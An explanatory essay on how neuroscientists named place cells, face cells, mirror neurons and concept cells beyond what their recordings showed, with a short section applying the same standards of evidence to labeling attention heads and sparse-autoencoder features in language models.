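# When a neuron's name outruns the evidence: mirror neurons, grandmother cells, face cells and place cells, and what they imply for labeling parts of AI models

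## What a neuron's name claims

The "Jennifer Aniston neuron" is a nerve cell in one epilepsy patient's hippocampus, a brain region that supports memory. Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005), in *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, showed the patient 87 pictures of people, animals, buildings and objects while an electrode recorded the cell's activity. The cell fired in response to all seven photographs of the actress Jennifer Aniston alone. It fired weakly or not at all in response to the other pictures, including those of her with the actor Brad Pitt.

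Neuroscientists have named many cells and brain areas this way, after whatever activated them in an early experiment. Place cells fire when a rat is in one part of its surroundings, face cells when a monkey sees a face, and mirror neurons when a monkey performs an action or watches someone else perform it. The Aniston neuron is a concept cell, a type that fires in response to varied pictures of one person or thing. The discovery of concept cells revived an older, half-joking idea of "grandmother cells". AI researchers now name the internal parts of language models in much the same way.

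A name like "place cell" attributes a function to part of a system, which goes further than recording when that part was active. In *Calling Names*, Bernard (2020) treats it as a concrete observation that some cells fire more in one part of an environment, but as a hypothesis that they code for place, which would mean that the brain builds a map of space. "Jennifer Aniston neuron" is just as ambiguous. It may mean only that the cell fired more to her photographs than to the 80 other pictures the patient was shown, that its firing stands for Aniston however she appears, or that the patient uses the cell to recognize or remember her.

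### Recording single neurons, and what fMRI measures instead

Neurons signal with brief electrical pulses called spikes. Recording the spikes of one cell requires surgery, because the electrode has to sit very close to it. In monkeys, researchers lower fine tungsten electrodes through an implanted chamber. In people, they depend on patients who need electrodes for medical reasons. *Single-cell recordings in the human medial temporal lobe* (Rey, Ison and colleagues, 2014) describes how this is usually done. Drugs fail to control the seizures of about a quarter of people with epilepsy, and surgeons may then implant electrodes for several days to find where the seizures start. Microwires 40 micrometers thick run through the hollow core of each electrode and stick out 3 to 5 millimeters beyond its tip. Doctors choose the sites on clinical grounds alone, and researchers record whatever cells happen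 to lie near the wires.

One wire usually picks up several cells. Software filters the signal to keep its fast fluctuations and marks a spike each time the voltage crosses a threshold. It then groups the spikes by shape, because spikes from different cells look different at the same wire. This step, called spike sorting, can reveal responses that would otherwise be missed. In a 16-minute recording that Rey and colleagues present, one wire picked up 17,439 spikes. A cell that produced only 1% of them fired selectively to a picture of the Taj Mahal, and this response was invisible until the software separated that cell's spikes from the rest. When the shapes are too similar to separate, researchers report the mixture of cells as a "multi-unit". Of the 993 units that Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded, 650 were multi-units, although the Aniston neuron was not one of them.

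A cell's firing rate is its number of spikes per second, measured in hertz (Hz). The Aniston neuron was almost silent before a picture appeared, averaging 0.02 spikes in the preceding 700 milliseconds. Between 300 and 600 milliseconds after her picture appeared, it averaged 4.85 spikes, or about 16 Hz. Other cells of the same type fire more at rest. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* reports one that rose from 3.65 Hz to 14.19 Hz for pictures of the actor Jackie Chan and for his written and spoken name. Whether a cell "responded" also depends on a cut-off. Quian Quiroga and colleagues required at least two spikes and a count more than five standard deviations above the baseline average. Of the 993 units, 132 met both criteria for at least one picture.

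Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) needs no surgery, but it tracks changes in blood oxygen rather than recording spikes. These changes depend on blood flow and on how much oxygen the tissue uses. According to Scientific American's *A Single Brain Cell Stores a Single Concept*, the signal typically reflects the power consumption of a few million cells. The review *Theoretical, Technical, and Analytical Foundations of Task-Based and Resting-State Functional Magnetic Resonance* explains that the signal also follows the input to a patch of tissue more closely than the spikes that leave it. Even the direction of a change can mislead. In *BOLD signal changes can oppose oxygen metabolism across the human cortex*, Epp, Castrillón and colleagues (2025) directly measured oxygen use alongside the fMRI signal in 40 volunteers who did mental arithmetic and recalled memories. In about 40% of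 the small volumes of brain with a significant signal change, oxygen use moved the opposite way. An area named from fMRI, such as the fusiform face area, may therefore contain many cells that the name does not fit.

### Tuning and the selectivity index

Tuning is how a cell's activity varies with some property of the stimulus or task. To measure it, an experimenter varies the property in steps, for example the angle of a bar, and plots the average firing rate at each step. The plot is called a tuning curve, and researchers commonly name the cell after its peak. But the cell's firing may be more informative about stimuli away from the peak. Butts and Goldman (2006), in *Tuning Curves, Neuronal Variability, and Sensory Coding*, show that when firing is reliable, it best distinguishes stimuli on the steep flank of the curve, where a small change in the stimulus changes the rate a lot. As firing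 gets noisier, the stimuli it distinguishes best shift to the peak.

Faces, houses and fruit do not lie along a scale, so for categories researchers often use a selectivity index instead:

index = (A − B) / (A + B)

A is the cell's average response to the category of interest and B is its average response to a comparison set, both measured above baseline. The index is 0 when A and B are equal, 1/3 when A is twice B, and 1 when B is zero. *Convolutional neural networks explain tuning properties of anterior, but not middle* applied the procedure from monkey experiments to artificial networks and counted a unit as face-selective if its index exceeded 1/3.

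Suppose a cell fires 30 spikes per second above baseline in response to faces, 20 to round objects such as oranges and clocks, and 5 to houses.

| Comparison set | Average response to the set (B) | Index for faces | Face-selective at a cut-off of 1/3? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Houses only | 5 | 25 / 35 = 0.71 | Yes |
| Half houses, half round objects | 12.5 | 17.5 / 42.5 = 0.41 | Yes |
| Round objects only | 20 | 10 / 50 = 0.20 | No |

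The cell is the same in all three rows. Published studies also use different comparison sets. *Color Tuning of Face-Selective Neurons in Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* compared faces with bodies and fruits. *The impact of stimulus size and orientation on individual face coding* compared them with headless bodies, hands, gadgets and fruits that the experimenters chose for their round, face-like outline. This is a harder test, so an index of 0.5 does not mean the same thing in both studies.

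The index also doesn't show how strongly or how consistently a cell responds. A cell that fires 3 spikes to faces and 1 to objects scores 0.5, as does one that fires 60 and 20. So some researchers also report d′ ("d-prime"), the difference between the two averages divided by the typical spread of responses within each category. A difference of 10 spikes per second gives a d′ of 2 if the spread is 5, but only 0.5 if the spread is 20. *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex* uses both measures. Neither measure can correct for a comparison set that leaves out the objects most likely to activate the cell.

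### Response, coding and causal claims

The response claim is the most modest reading of a name. It says only that the unit is more active for X than for the alternatives tested, and it is false if the difference disappears when someone repeats the comparison. Such a difference could well arise by chance, since an average session in the 2005 study tested 47 units against 89 pictures. Quian Quiroga and colleagues therefore measured how well the cell's firing separated the seven Aniston photographs from the rest, then did the same for 99 random groups of seven pictures. None of the random groups was separated as well.

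If the cell also responds to some new picture, that refutes only the stronger claim that it fires to X and to nothing else, which no finite set of pictures could establish anyway. Researchers can also make exclusivity part of a definition. Niediek, Reber and colleagues (2026), in *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, found 339 units that responded to at least one picture, and set aside the 25 that responded to more than one. They reserved the name "concept cell" for the 86 of the remaining 314 that also responded to the written name of what the picture showed. They add that any unresponsive unit might have qualified if they had shown its preferred concept.

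Information theory gives a way to measure how much the choice of alternatives matters. Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience*, write s for the property of interest and r for the neural response. H(s) and H(r) are the uncertainty about each, in bits, and I(s;r) is the amount by which knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other. Then

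sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s;r) / H(r)

Sensitivity is high when an observer can work out the property from the response, and specificity is high when the property explains most of the variation in the response. Suppose that a perfectly reliable cell fires only to Aniston and to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. If an experimenter shows pictures of Aniston, Halle Berry and Julia Roberts in equal numbers, the cell indicates without error whether each picture shows Aniston, and both measures equal 1. If the experimenter adds an equal number of pictures of Kudrow, H(s) is 0.81 bits, H(r) is 1 bit and I(s;r) is 0.31 bits, so sensitivity drops to 0.38 and specificity to 0.31. Something similar happened with the real cell. Its discoverers recount in Scientific American that when they repeated the experiment the next day with more pictures related to Aniston, the cell also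 fired to Kudrow.

The coding claim is that the unit's activity carries information about X in the same form across stimuli and tasks. Pohl and colleagues illustrate the main threat to it with apples. If every ripe apple in an experiment is red and every unripe one green, a cell that tracks color will look like a cell that tracks ripeness. Only apples that are ripe and green can separate the two. The corresponding measure is invariance, where n stands for some other property, here color, and the vertical bar means "with s held fixed":

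invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s)

It equals 1 when n explains none of the variation in the response that s leaves unexplained. The coding claim is doubtful if a rival property accounts for the activity, or if the relation between X and firing changes from one condition to another. Researchers often check for such a change with cross-decoding, in which they train a classifier to read X from the activity in one condition and test it in another. A failed test doesn't necessarily refute the coding claim because, as Pohl and colleagues point out, a brain may represent some properties only when a task requires them.

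Successful decoding also doesn't show what the brain does with the information. *Decoding the Brain* argues that extracting information from brain activity does not show that the brain represents it, and that experimenters also need evidence linking the pattern of activity to behavior. For example, activity might spill over into an area that plays no part in the task, and a classifier could still identify the stimulus from that activity.

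The remaining claim, the causal one, is that the system uses the unit's activity to do X, so changing the activity changes the behavior. The direct test is to stimulate, silence or remove the unit while keeping everything else the same. If behavior that depends on X doesn't change, the claim is in doubt but not necessarily false, because other cells may carry the same information. Rey and colleagues cite an estimate that up to a million of the about one billion neurons in the medial temporal lobe (the hippocampus and the areas around it) take part in representing one concept. Nobody would expect a patient to forget Jennifer Aniston after losing one of them, so a causal claim about concept cells has to be about a population of cells, and it has to state which behavior they affect. The discoverers of the Aniston neuron believe that the patient did not need it to recognize her, but did need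 it to form new memories involving her.

An intervention can change behavior and still support a wrong name. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, applied standard neuroscience methods to a simulation of the chip in an early Atari games console, a chip that engineers understand completely. Some transistors' switching varied strongly with the brightness of the last pixel drawn, although they have no direct role in setting brightness. The researchers then removed each of the 3,510 transistors in turn and checked whether three games would still start. Of these removals, 1,565 had no effect and 1,560 stopped all three games. Some of the others stopped only one game, so someone might call one of those transistors a "Donkey Kong transistor". These transistors carry out simple operations, such as addition, that the game happened to need.

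### Names that hold, narrow or fail

A later experiment can have one of three outcomes for a name. The name holds if the claim behind it survives new stimuli and tasks that could have refuted it. Quian Quiroga and colleagues ran several such tests on another cell. It fired in response to photographs of Halle Berry, a drawing of her, pictures of her in costume as Catwoman and the written words "Halle Berry", but not in response to other people dressed as Catwoman.

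Researchers narrow a name when the original claim is too strong but the evidence still supports a weaker one. The Kudrow result showed that the Aniston neuron does not fire to Aniston alone, but it still fires far more to her than to most other people. A name fails when the response does not replicate, when another property explains it better, or when the system does not use the activity for the function in the name. For example, if color explains everything that a "ripeness cell" does, the name is wrong even if the first recordings were accurate.

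It can be hard to tell whether a new description narrows a neuron's name or only protects it from contrary evidence. The discoverers of the Aniston neuron note in Scientific American that it could be described as a cell for the two blond women in *Friends*, and they consider it a semantic question whether that makes it a grandmother cell. The question is more than semantic if the new description leads to a prediction. For instance, a cell for the whole cast should also fire to the male actors. If people widen the description after each surprise, no result can count against it.

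### Terms for the parts of AI models

The same three claims apply to labels inside AI models. Most current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that splits text into words or pieces of words. The model keeps a long list of numbers for each position in the text, and a stack of layers updates these lists in turn until the model can predict what comes next.

An attention head is a component of a transformer that copies information between positions. At each position, it assigns weights to that position and the earlier ones, then brings in a mixture of their information based on those weights. In "Anna opened the door because she was hot", a head might carry information about Anna to the word "she". A large model contains many heads, and researchers often name one after the copying pattern they see in a set of test texts.

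A feature is a direction in a model's internal activity that researchers take to stand for one property. That activity is a list of numbers, a direction is a fixed pattern across them, and the feature is active to the degree that the pattern is present. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024), who compare methods from neuroscience and AI research, give the Golden Gate Bridge and gender bias as examples. They note that features do not correspond neatly to a network's individual neurons when those neurons are polysemantic. A polysemantic neuron, head or feature responds to several unrelated things, such as legal citations, recipes and Korean text. A cell that fires to both Jennifer Aniston and Lisa Kudrow is not a clear case of polysemanticity, since the two actresses are closely associated.

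A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that researchers train to find features. It rewrites the model's activity x as a sum of learned directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is a direction and each f is that direction's strength for a given text. There are usually many more directions than numbers in x, but training pushes most of the strengths to zero, so only a few features describe any one piece of text. A person or another language model names the features after training, often by reading the texts on which each feature is strongest, evidence that by itself supports only a response claim.

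Ablation means removing a component's output, or replacing it with something uninformative such as its average over many texts, and rerunning the model to see what it can no longer do. It is like a brain lesion, except that the experimenter can remove exactly one component, restore it and repeat the test on as many texts as needed. Like removing a transistor, ablation shows which of the tested behaviors depend on the component.

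## The first recordings and the names they produced

### Place cells: eight units out of 76

The first report of place cells, O'Keefe and Dostrovsky's *The hippocampus as a spatial map* (1971), is based on eight of the 76 units they recorded from the hippocampus and an adjoining area in 23 rats. They placed each rat on a raised platform measuring 24 by 36 centimeters. A white curtain enclosed three sides, and the fourth gave a view of the laboratory. They noted when each unit fired as the rat walked, ate, groomed or slept, and also tested its response to clicks, odors, moving lights and touch. They sorted the units by what seemed to make them fire, without a numerical threshold.

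Twenty-one units fired during movements such as walking and sniffing, and 14 varied with the rat's arousal or attention. Two seemed to depend on what the rat expected, including one that fired when the rat sniffed its own water dish but not another dish. The researchers found no consistent trigger for 31 units. The remaining eight fired only, or most strongly, when the rat was in a certain part of the platform and facing a certain way.

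Location alone was seldom enough to make the units fire. Five of the eight fired only when the rat was moderately aroused, and four of those five also required a particular sensory stimulus. The clearest example fired only when the rat faced certain directions and an experimenter held it down with a hand across its back. A loose grip around the trunk had no effect, and switching off the lights stopped the response. The unit fired much less when the researchers moved the rat to another spot, which they took as evidence that position mattered as well as direction. A second unit, a hundredth of a millimeter away, responded to anything that moved in front of the rat, but when the rat was moderately aroused, the unit responded only within one range of positions.

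O'Keefe and Dostrovsky tested simpler explanations. They rotated the platform in case the rat was following a smell or texture, turned off noisy equipment and blocked parts of the view. None of this had much effect. More drastic changes, such as removing the curtain, eventually disrupted two units, but by then the rats were exploring as if they were somewhere new. The researchers suspected that each unit relied on several interchangeable cues. They did not compare enclosures of different shapes or sizes, or give the rats a task that required them to know where they were. The platform was so small that a rat could hardly change position without changing what it saw and touched.

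O'Keefe and Dostrovsky nevertheless proposed that the hippocampus supplies the rest of the brain with a spatial map. In their model, a unit for the rat's current orientation, combined with a signal that the rat was about to move, would activate the units for the next orientation. The rat could then anticipate what it would sense there. The psychologist Edward Tolman had already written about "cognitive maps" in 1948, and researchers knew that rats with hippocampal damage did badly in mazes. O'Keefe and Dostrovsky presented their eight spatial units as support for the map theory. The movement units outnumbered the spatial ones by more than two to one, so someone who started from the numbers alone might have named the hippocampus after movement.

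O'Keefe and Conway (1978) called the cells "place units" and gathered better evidence about them, using a maze with four cues that the experimenters controlled. When they removed some of the cues, they found that a few units depended on just one or two. Others kept firing in the same place as long as any two of the four remained, so no single cue could explain their activity. O'Keefe and Conway summarized the earlier work as showing that hippocampal cells fire in one part of an environment and not in others. They did not mention direction or touch in that summary.

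In the same year, O'Keefe and Nadel expanded the proposal into a book, *The Hippocampus as a Cognitive Map*. They later listed "place-coded neurones" among the basic facts that the book set out to combine, though the phrase already includes the claim that the neurons code for place. They also extended the theory to people, proposing spatial maps in one half of the brain and maps of meaning, which support language, in the other.

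Later retellings simplify the discovery further. Thompson and Parkinson (2024), in *Interactions between neural representations of the social and spatial environment*, describe cells that fire when an unrestrained rat is in a particular location on a testing platform. This fairly describes many cells found since, but the clearest cell reported in 1971 fired only while someone was holding the rat.

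### Grandmother cells before any recording

The name "grandmother cell" came from a story, not a recording. Around 1969, Jerome Lettvin, a neuroscientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told his students about a fictional brain surgeon who removes all of the several thousand cells that stand for a patient's mother, then moves on to grandmother cells. The name became shorthand for the idea that individual neurons stand for individual people or things, and textbooks mostly mentioned it to reject it.

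The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had already proposed a serious version of the grandmother cell in 1967. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel had found cells in the visual cortex that respond to lines at a particular angle, and had suggested that cells at later stages combine the outputs of earlier ones. Konorski reasoned that if this combining continued, the last stage would contain "gnostic units", each representing a whole perception such as a familiar face. He also drew on evidence from patients who could no longer recognize one kind of thing after brain damage. In 1972 Horace Barlow proposed "cardinal cells", which would represent what a person sees through the combined activity of a small group of them. The name alludes to William James's "pontifical cell" of 1890, a single cell to which consciousness would be attached.

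Lettvin, Konorski and Barlow all assumed that several cells would stand for the same thing, which answers the common objection that a person would forget their grandmother if the one cell for her died. Their idea was hard to test because a researcher had to find a cell's preferred person or object among everything the subject might know.

### Face cells and the fusiform face area

Konorski had predicted cells for faces and limbs, and Charles Gross and his colleagues soon found examples in monkeys. In 1969 they described cells in the inferotemporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing, that were sensitive to the shape, size and color of what an anesthetized monkey was shown. One cell responded only weakly to simple shapes but strongly to the silhouette of a monkey's hand. The researchers discovered such selective responses partly by accident, after waving a hand in front of the screen,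 and then compared how cells responded to whatever paper cutouts they could make. In the early 1980s, Gross's group and David Perrett and his colleagues published fuller accounts of cells that responded more strongly to faces than to other objects.

The name "face cell" therefore mainly described how the cells responded. They fired more to faces than to the other things the researchers had tried, but most responded to many different faces, unlike the gnostic units for individuals that Konorski had imagined.

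The name "fusiform face area" came with a stronger claim. In *The Fusiform Face Area*, published in 1997, Nancy Kanwisher, Josh McDermott and Marvin Chun used fMRI to look for a brain region that responded more to faces than to common objects. They found one in the fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain, in 12 of 15 volunteers. In further tests, each with five people, the region responded more to faces than to scrambled faces, houses or hands. It still responded more to faces than to hands when the volunteers had to spot repeated pictures.

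Kanwisher and her colleagues designed these comparisons to rule out other explanations. If the region responded to any part of the human body, for example, hands should have activated it as much as faces did. They concluded that the region was selectively involved in perceiving faces, and in their subtitle they called it a "module" specialized for that purpose. This is a claim about function, but they had measured only differences in response. They had tested only a few kinds of object and had not disrupted the region to see whether recognition suffered. fMRI also could not show what individual cells were doing.

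Doris Tsao, Winrich Freiwald and their colleagues addressed that last gap in monkeys in 2006. They used fMRI to find the largest face patch in each of two macaques, then lowered electrodes into it and showed the monkeys 96 images of faces, bodies, fruits, gadgets, hands and scrambled patterns. Of the cells that responded to images, 97% strongly preferred faces. This made it much harder to argue that the fMRI signal came from a mixture of cells with unrelated preferences. But the title of their paper, *A Cortical Region Consisting Entirely of Face-Selective Cells*, describes selectivity relative to 96 images the experimenters had chosen.

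### Concept cells: what 51 of the 993 units did

The human recordings that led to the name "Jennifer Aniston neuron" came closest to matching Konorski's idea. To find each cell's preferred stimulus, Quian Quiroga and colleagues tested their eight patients in two stages. In the first session, they showed an average of 94 pictures, some chosen after an interview with the patient. In a later session, they showed three to eight different pictures of each person or thing that had made at least one unit fire. Each picture appeared six times, for one second each time. Patients only had to press a key to indicate whether it showed a human face.

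Of the 132 units that responded in these later sessions, the researchers classed 51 as "invariant", meaning activated "mainly, albeit not necessarily uniquely" by different pictures of one person or thing. To qualify, a unit had to pass the test used for the Aniston neuron, a comparison with 99 random groups of pictures. The test's score is the chance that a random picture of the person or thing draws more spikes than a random picture of something else, with ties counted as half. A score of 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation. The 51 scores ranged from 0.76 to 1.00, with a median of 0.94.

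The criterion allows a unit to respond to more than one thing, and eight of the 51 units responded to two people, or to a person and an object. Popular accounts have missed this. In *The Legend of Grandmother Cells Continues*, Zimmer (2009) wrote that the 51 neurons responded to only a single person or thing. In addition, 21 of the 51 were multi-units rather than single cells.

Of the 51 units, 38 responded to people, six to landmarks, five to animals and two to food. One of the landmark units responded to photographs of both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple. The patient had identified both buildings as the Opera House, so the researchers counted them as one. The buildings' somewhat similar appearance could explain the response to the photographs, but the unit also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" and not to "Eiffel Tower". Across all the patients, eight of the 132 responsive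 units responded selectively to a person or thing and to its written name. These eight are the strongest evidence in the study that the firing depended on identity rather than appearance.

The researchers were more cautious than the name "grandmother cell" suggests, and denied having shown that single neurons code uniquely for single things. They noted that some units responded to two things. They had also found effective pictures after trying only a tiny fraction of the possible ones, which would be unlikely if each cell had just one preferred subject. They did claim that these cells, which were only later called "concept cells," represent people and things in an abstract form that only a few neurons need to signal. They also suggested that such a code could help store long-term memories, but a face-spotting task could not test that.

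### Mirror neurons and the claim of "understanding"

Mirror neurons were discovered by accident. According to Nautilus' *A Closer Look at the Science of Mirror Neurons* (2024), Vittorio Gallese was studying movement in monkeys at the University of Parma in 1991 when he picked up some objects to show to one of the animals. Neurons that had fired when the monkey grasped the objects fired again as it watched him. They were in area F5 of the premotor cortex, a region that helps prepare movements, and nobody had expected cells there to respond to the sight of someone else's movements.

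The title of the first report, *Understanding motor events* (1992), already named a function. In its abstract, di Pellegrino and colleagues proposed that premotor neurons can retrieve a movement based on the "meaning" of an observed action. Four years later, Gallese, Fadiga and colleagues gave a detailed account in *Action recognition in the premotor cortex* (1996) and called the cells mirror neurons. They recorded 532 neurons from area F5 in two macaques while an experimenter grasped, placed and manipulated food and other objects in front of them. Ninety-two neurons, or 17%, fired both when the monkey acted and when it watched.

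Fifty-one of the 92 neurons fired at the sight of only one kind of hand action, most often grasping. The neurons did not respond to food by itself, and responded little or not at all when the experimenter mimed a grasp with no object or used pliers. To check whether the monkeys were simply moving, Gallese and colleagues recorded from hand and mouth muscles, which stayed inactive while the monkey watched, and from 49 neurons in the primary motor cortex, none of which responded to the experimenter's actions. They also tested 14 of the mirror neurons while the monkey grasped in the dark, to check that the neurons weren't just responding to the sight of its own hand, and all 14 still fired.

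They then compared the actions that activated each neuron in the two conditions:

| Match between doing and watching | Neurons | Share of the 92 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict: same action, done in the same way | 29 | 31.5% |
| Broad: one type of grip when doing, several when watching | 7 | 7.6% |
| Broad: one action when doing, two or more when watching | 46 | 50.0% |
| Broad: grasping by hand when doing, by hand or mouth when watching | 3 | 3.3% |
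| No clear match | 7 | 7.6% |

The three broad groups make up 60.9% of the mirror neurons and are included in the 92% for which Gallese and colleagues reported a clear relationship. The largest group makes that figure less informative, because its neurons, half of all the mirror neurons, fired during one of the monkey's own actions but at the sight of at least two. If such a neuron fires when the monkey grasps and when it sees either grasping or placing, its firing alone does not indicate which of the two the monkey has seen.

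Even the strict matches rest on a coarse comparison. Pomper, Shams and colleagues (2023), in *Non-shared coding of observed and executed actions prevails in macaque ventral premotor*, point out that the 1996 classification used a yes-or-no criterion: whether a neuron's firing differed from its baseline during an action. Suppose a neuron with a baseline of 5 spikes per second fires at 40 when the monkey grasps something and 15 when the monkey places it, but at 15 when the monkey watches grasping and 40 when it watches placing. The neuron responds to both actions in both conditions, so the criterion finds a match even though the preference has flipped. The percentages therefore support the claim that neurons respond during both acting and watching, but they cannot establish a shared code, meaning a mapping from actions to firing that stays the same in both conditions. Later experiments compared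 the firing rates themselves.

The Parma group also used more than one definition of the name. In *Premotor cortex and the recognition of motor actions*, Rizzolatti, Fadiga and colleagues (1996) applied "mirror neuron" to any cell that fired when the monkey watched a meaningful hand action. About 20% of 300 neurons qualified, and 79% of those also fired during the monkey's own movements. Gallese and colleagues gave the name only to the 92 cells that did both, and called another 25 cells, which responded only to watching, "mirror-like". Together, these two groups make up 22% of their 532 neurons, and 79% of the combined group fired in both conditions, so the two papers found nearly the same proportions despite their different definitions.

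Kilner and Lemon, in *What We Know Currently about Mirror Neurons* (2013), found that the proportion of F5 neurons described as mirror neurons ranged from 9.8% to 49.8% across 11 papers and tended to rise over time. They attribute the rise mostly to sampling, since later researchers often first selected cells that were active during grasping, then tested whether those cells responded to observed actions.

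Gallese and colleagues wrote that terms such as "grasping neurons" were purely descriptive and neutral about function. They offered imitation learning and "understanding" as possible functions, and defined understanding as the ability to recognize that someone is performing an action, tell it apart from similar actions, and use this information to act appropriately. Rizzolatti and colleagues used almost the same definition, but considered it very likely that monkeys' understanding of others was based on matching observed and executed actions. They also suggested that human speech had evolved from such a mechanism.

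Both groups argued against a simpler explanation, that the neurons fired because the monkey was preparing to make the same movement. The monkey did not copy what it saw, and the neurons stopped firing when the food moved within its reach, just when preparation should have increased. Rizzolatti and colleagues also tested some neurons with a second monkey as the actor, while the monkey being recorded had its hands restrained and received no food. One of the neurons they show responded to the other monkey's grasp much as it did to the experimenter's.

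These controls make movement preparation and the expectation of food less likely explanations, but they don't test understanding. The monkeys never had to distinguish one observed action from another or use what they had seen to choose a response, and the researchers did not silence the neurons to see what the monkeys could no longer do. The researchers instead inferred understanding, arguing that if watching an action evokes the same activity as performing it, the monkey can recognize what the action means from what it knows about its own actions. This inference requires a shared code, which a yes-or-no criterion could not establish.

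## Concept cells and the limits of a hundred pictures

A neuron that fires to one picture out of a hundred may also fire to many things the patient wasn't shown. An adult knows thousands of people, places and objects, and a recording session can test only about 100. Researchers can't test the rest, but they can use the responses to the pictures they showed to estimate how many would activate a typical cell.

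### Estimating how many things activate a cell

Waydo, Kraskov and colleagues (2006), in *Sparse Representation in the Human Medial Temporal Lobe*, made this estimate using a quantity called sparseness, written a. It is the fraction of all the things a person knows that would make a given cell fire. A strict grandmother cell, with one preferred item among 10,000 known ones, has a sparseness of 0.01%. If an experimenter picks n items at random, the chance that the cell fires to exactly k of them is

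P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] × aᵏ × (1 − a)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Suppose that a is 0.5%, so the cell fires to 50 of 10,000 known items. The chance of each outcome then depends on how many pictures the patient sees:

| Pictures shown | No response | Response to exactly one | Response to two or more | Share of responsive cells that seem to have a single item |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.61 | 0.30 | 0.09 | 77% |
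| 500 | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 22% |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 3% |

With 100 pictures, about three-quarters of the cells that respond at all appear to have one preferred item, although each of them has 50.

Waydo and colleagues estimated the sparseness, a, from the observed responses. A single cell gives only a rough estimate. If every value of a is equally likely beforehand, a cell that fires to one of 100 pictures most probably has a sparseness near 1%, but values up to about 4.6% remain plausible. They therefore used 1,425 units from 34 sessions with 11 patients. For each session, they counted the units that responded to at least one picture and the pictures that activated at least one unit, then calculated which values of a would best explain those counts.

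When they counted only responses that exceeded the baseline by five standard deviations, as in the 2005 study, their average estimate of sparseness, the share of objects a cell responds to, was 0.54%, and the most probable value was 0.23%. A looser cut-off of three standard deviations raised these figures to 1.2% and 0.70%. They concluded that sparseness most likely lies between 0.2% and 1%. If an adult recognizes 10,000 to 30,000 objects, a sparseness of 0.54% means that each cell responds to roughly 50 to 150 of them.

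A cruder calculation supports the same conclusion. If every cell had one preferred item out of 10,000, about 1% of cells would respond in a session of 100 pictures, or perhaps 3% of units if each unit combined signals from three cells. In the 2005 study, 13% of the units responded.

Waydo and colleagues nevertheless regard their figure as an upper bound. The patients saw mostly familiar people and places, which may activate more cells than unfamiliar ones do. The electrodes also miss cells that stay silent. In one part of the hippocampus, 120 to 140 neurons may lie within range of an electrode, yet researchers usually identify only one to five of them. However, some of the recorded cells may have nothing to do with recognizing objects, and excluding them would raise the estimate. When Waydo and colleagues left out half of the unresponsive cells, the average estimate rose from 0.54% to 0.9%.

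### Testing related pictures

Sparseness is only a count, so it doesn't show whether the 50 items that activate a cell have anything in common. The Aniston neuron also fired to Lisa Kudrow when it was retested, which suggests that they may. The neuron's discoverers describe similar cases in Scientific American. A cell that fired to Luke Skywalker also fired to Yoda, another responded to two basketball players, and a third responded to one of the researchers and to colleagues of his who had worked with the patient. They prefer the name "concept cell" to "grandmother cell" partly because a cell that responds to more than one thing tends to respond to closely related things.

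That tendency may be weaker than it looks. The researchers retested the Aniston neuron with more pictures related to Aniston, which made responses to related items far easier to find than responses to unrelated ones. A fair test would need many related and unrelated pictures.

In *Sparse but not 'Grandmother-cell' coding in the medial temporal lobe* (2008), Quian Quiroga, Kreiman and colleagues accepted that cells with such rare and abstract responses could in principle be grandmother cells, but argued that this was unlikely. They and their critics largely agree about what the cells did in the experiments, but disagree about what it implies when a cell also responds to a second person.

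### The case for grandmother cells

In 2009 the psychologist Jeffrey Bowers argued that the brain does use grandmother cells, and that a cell can respond to several things while coding for only one. In some computer models of reading, for example, the unit that stands for one word also becomes partly active when the model reads a similar word. The Aniston neuron might likewise stand for Aniston alone and fire in response to Kudrow because Kudrow brings Aniston to mind. The position is coherent, but it needs an independent way to tell which of a cell's triggers the cell codes for.

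In *Grandmother cells and the storage capacity of the human brain*, the physicists John Collins and Dezhe Jin defend such cells with an argument that leads to numerical predictions. They begin with the objection that one cell per thing wastes neurons. N cells that are either on or off can form 2ᴺ patterns, but can stand for only N things if each has its own cell. Collins and Jin reply that this counts patterns of activity, whereas the brain stores memories in the connections between neurons. They estimate that a connection holds about one bit and that a neuron has about 10,000 connections. If everything someone remembers about a person amounts to 10,000 bits, then remembering 5,000 people takes 50 million connections, which is as many as 5,000 neurons have. The brain could then give each person a cell with almost no extra neurons.

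This reply doesn't work for the cells that provide input to the memory system, because they have to represent any face, including new ones. A brain with grandmother cells would therefore also need cells that respond to many things. Collins and Jin expected two populations, a small one whose cells respond fairly often and a very large one whose cells almost never do. Waydo and colleagues had assumed that all cells share one sparseness, which in effect rules out grandmother cells.

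There were already signs that this assumption was wrong. At a sparseness of 0.54%, Waydo and colleagues expected 15.9 units per session to respond but found only 7.9. The number of pictures that drew a response was close to the prediction, at 16.4 instead of 17.9, so the responding cells each responded to more pictures than predicted.

Collins and Jin's fit mistakenly took 51 to be the number of units that responded to a single picture. In the 2005 study, 51 was the number of "invariant" units, eight of which responded to two things. Magyar and Collins (2014), in *Two-population model for MTL neurons*, corrected this by using full response counts from a later study, in which patients saw 97 pictures on average. The table compares the counts for 1,194 units in the hippocampus with each fitted model's predictions, to the nearest five units.

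| Pictures that activated the unit | Units observed | Prediction if all units respond to 0.26% of pictures | Prediction if 6% of units respond to 2.6% of pictures and the rest to 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,019 | 930 | 1,025 |
| One | 113 | 235 | 115 |
| Two or more | 62 | 30 | 55 |

A model in which all units have the same sparseness predicts about twice as many units that respond to only one picture as the researchers found, and only half as many that respond to several. A model with two populations, each with its own sparseness, fits far better in both the hippocampus and the entorhinal cortex, which is the main source of input to the hippocampus. The two-population model fits the nearby parahippocampal cortex poorly.

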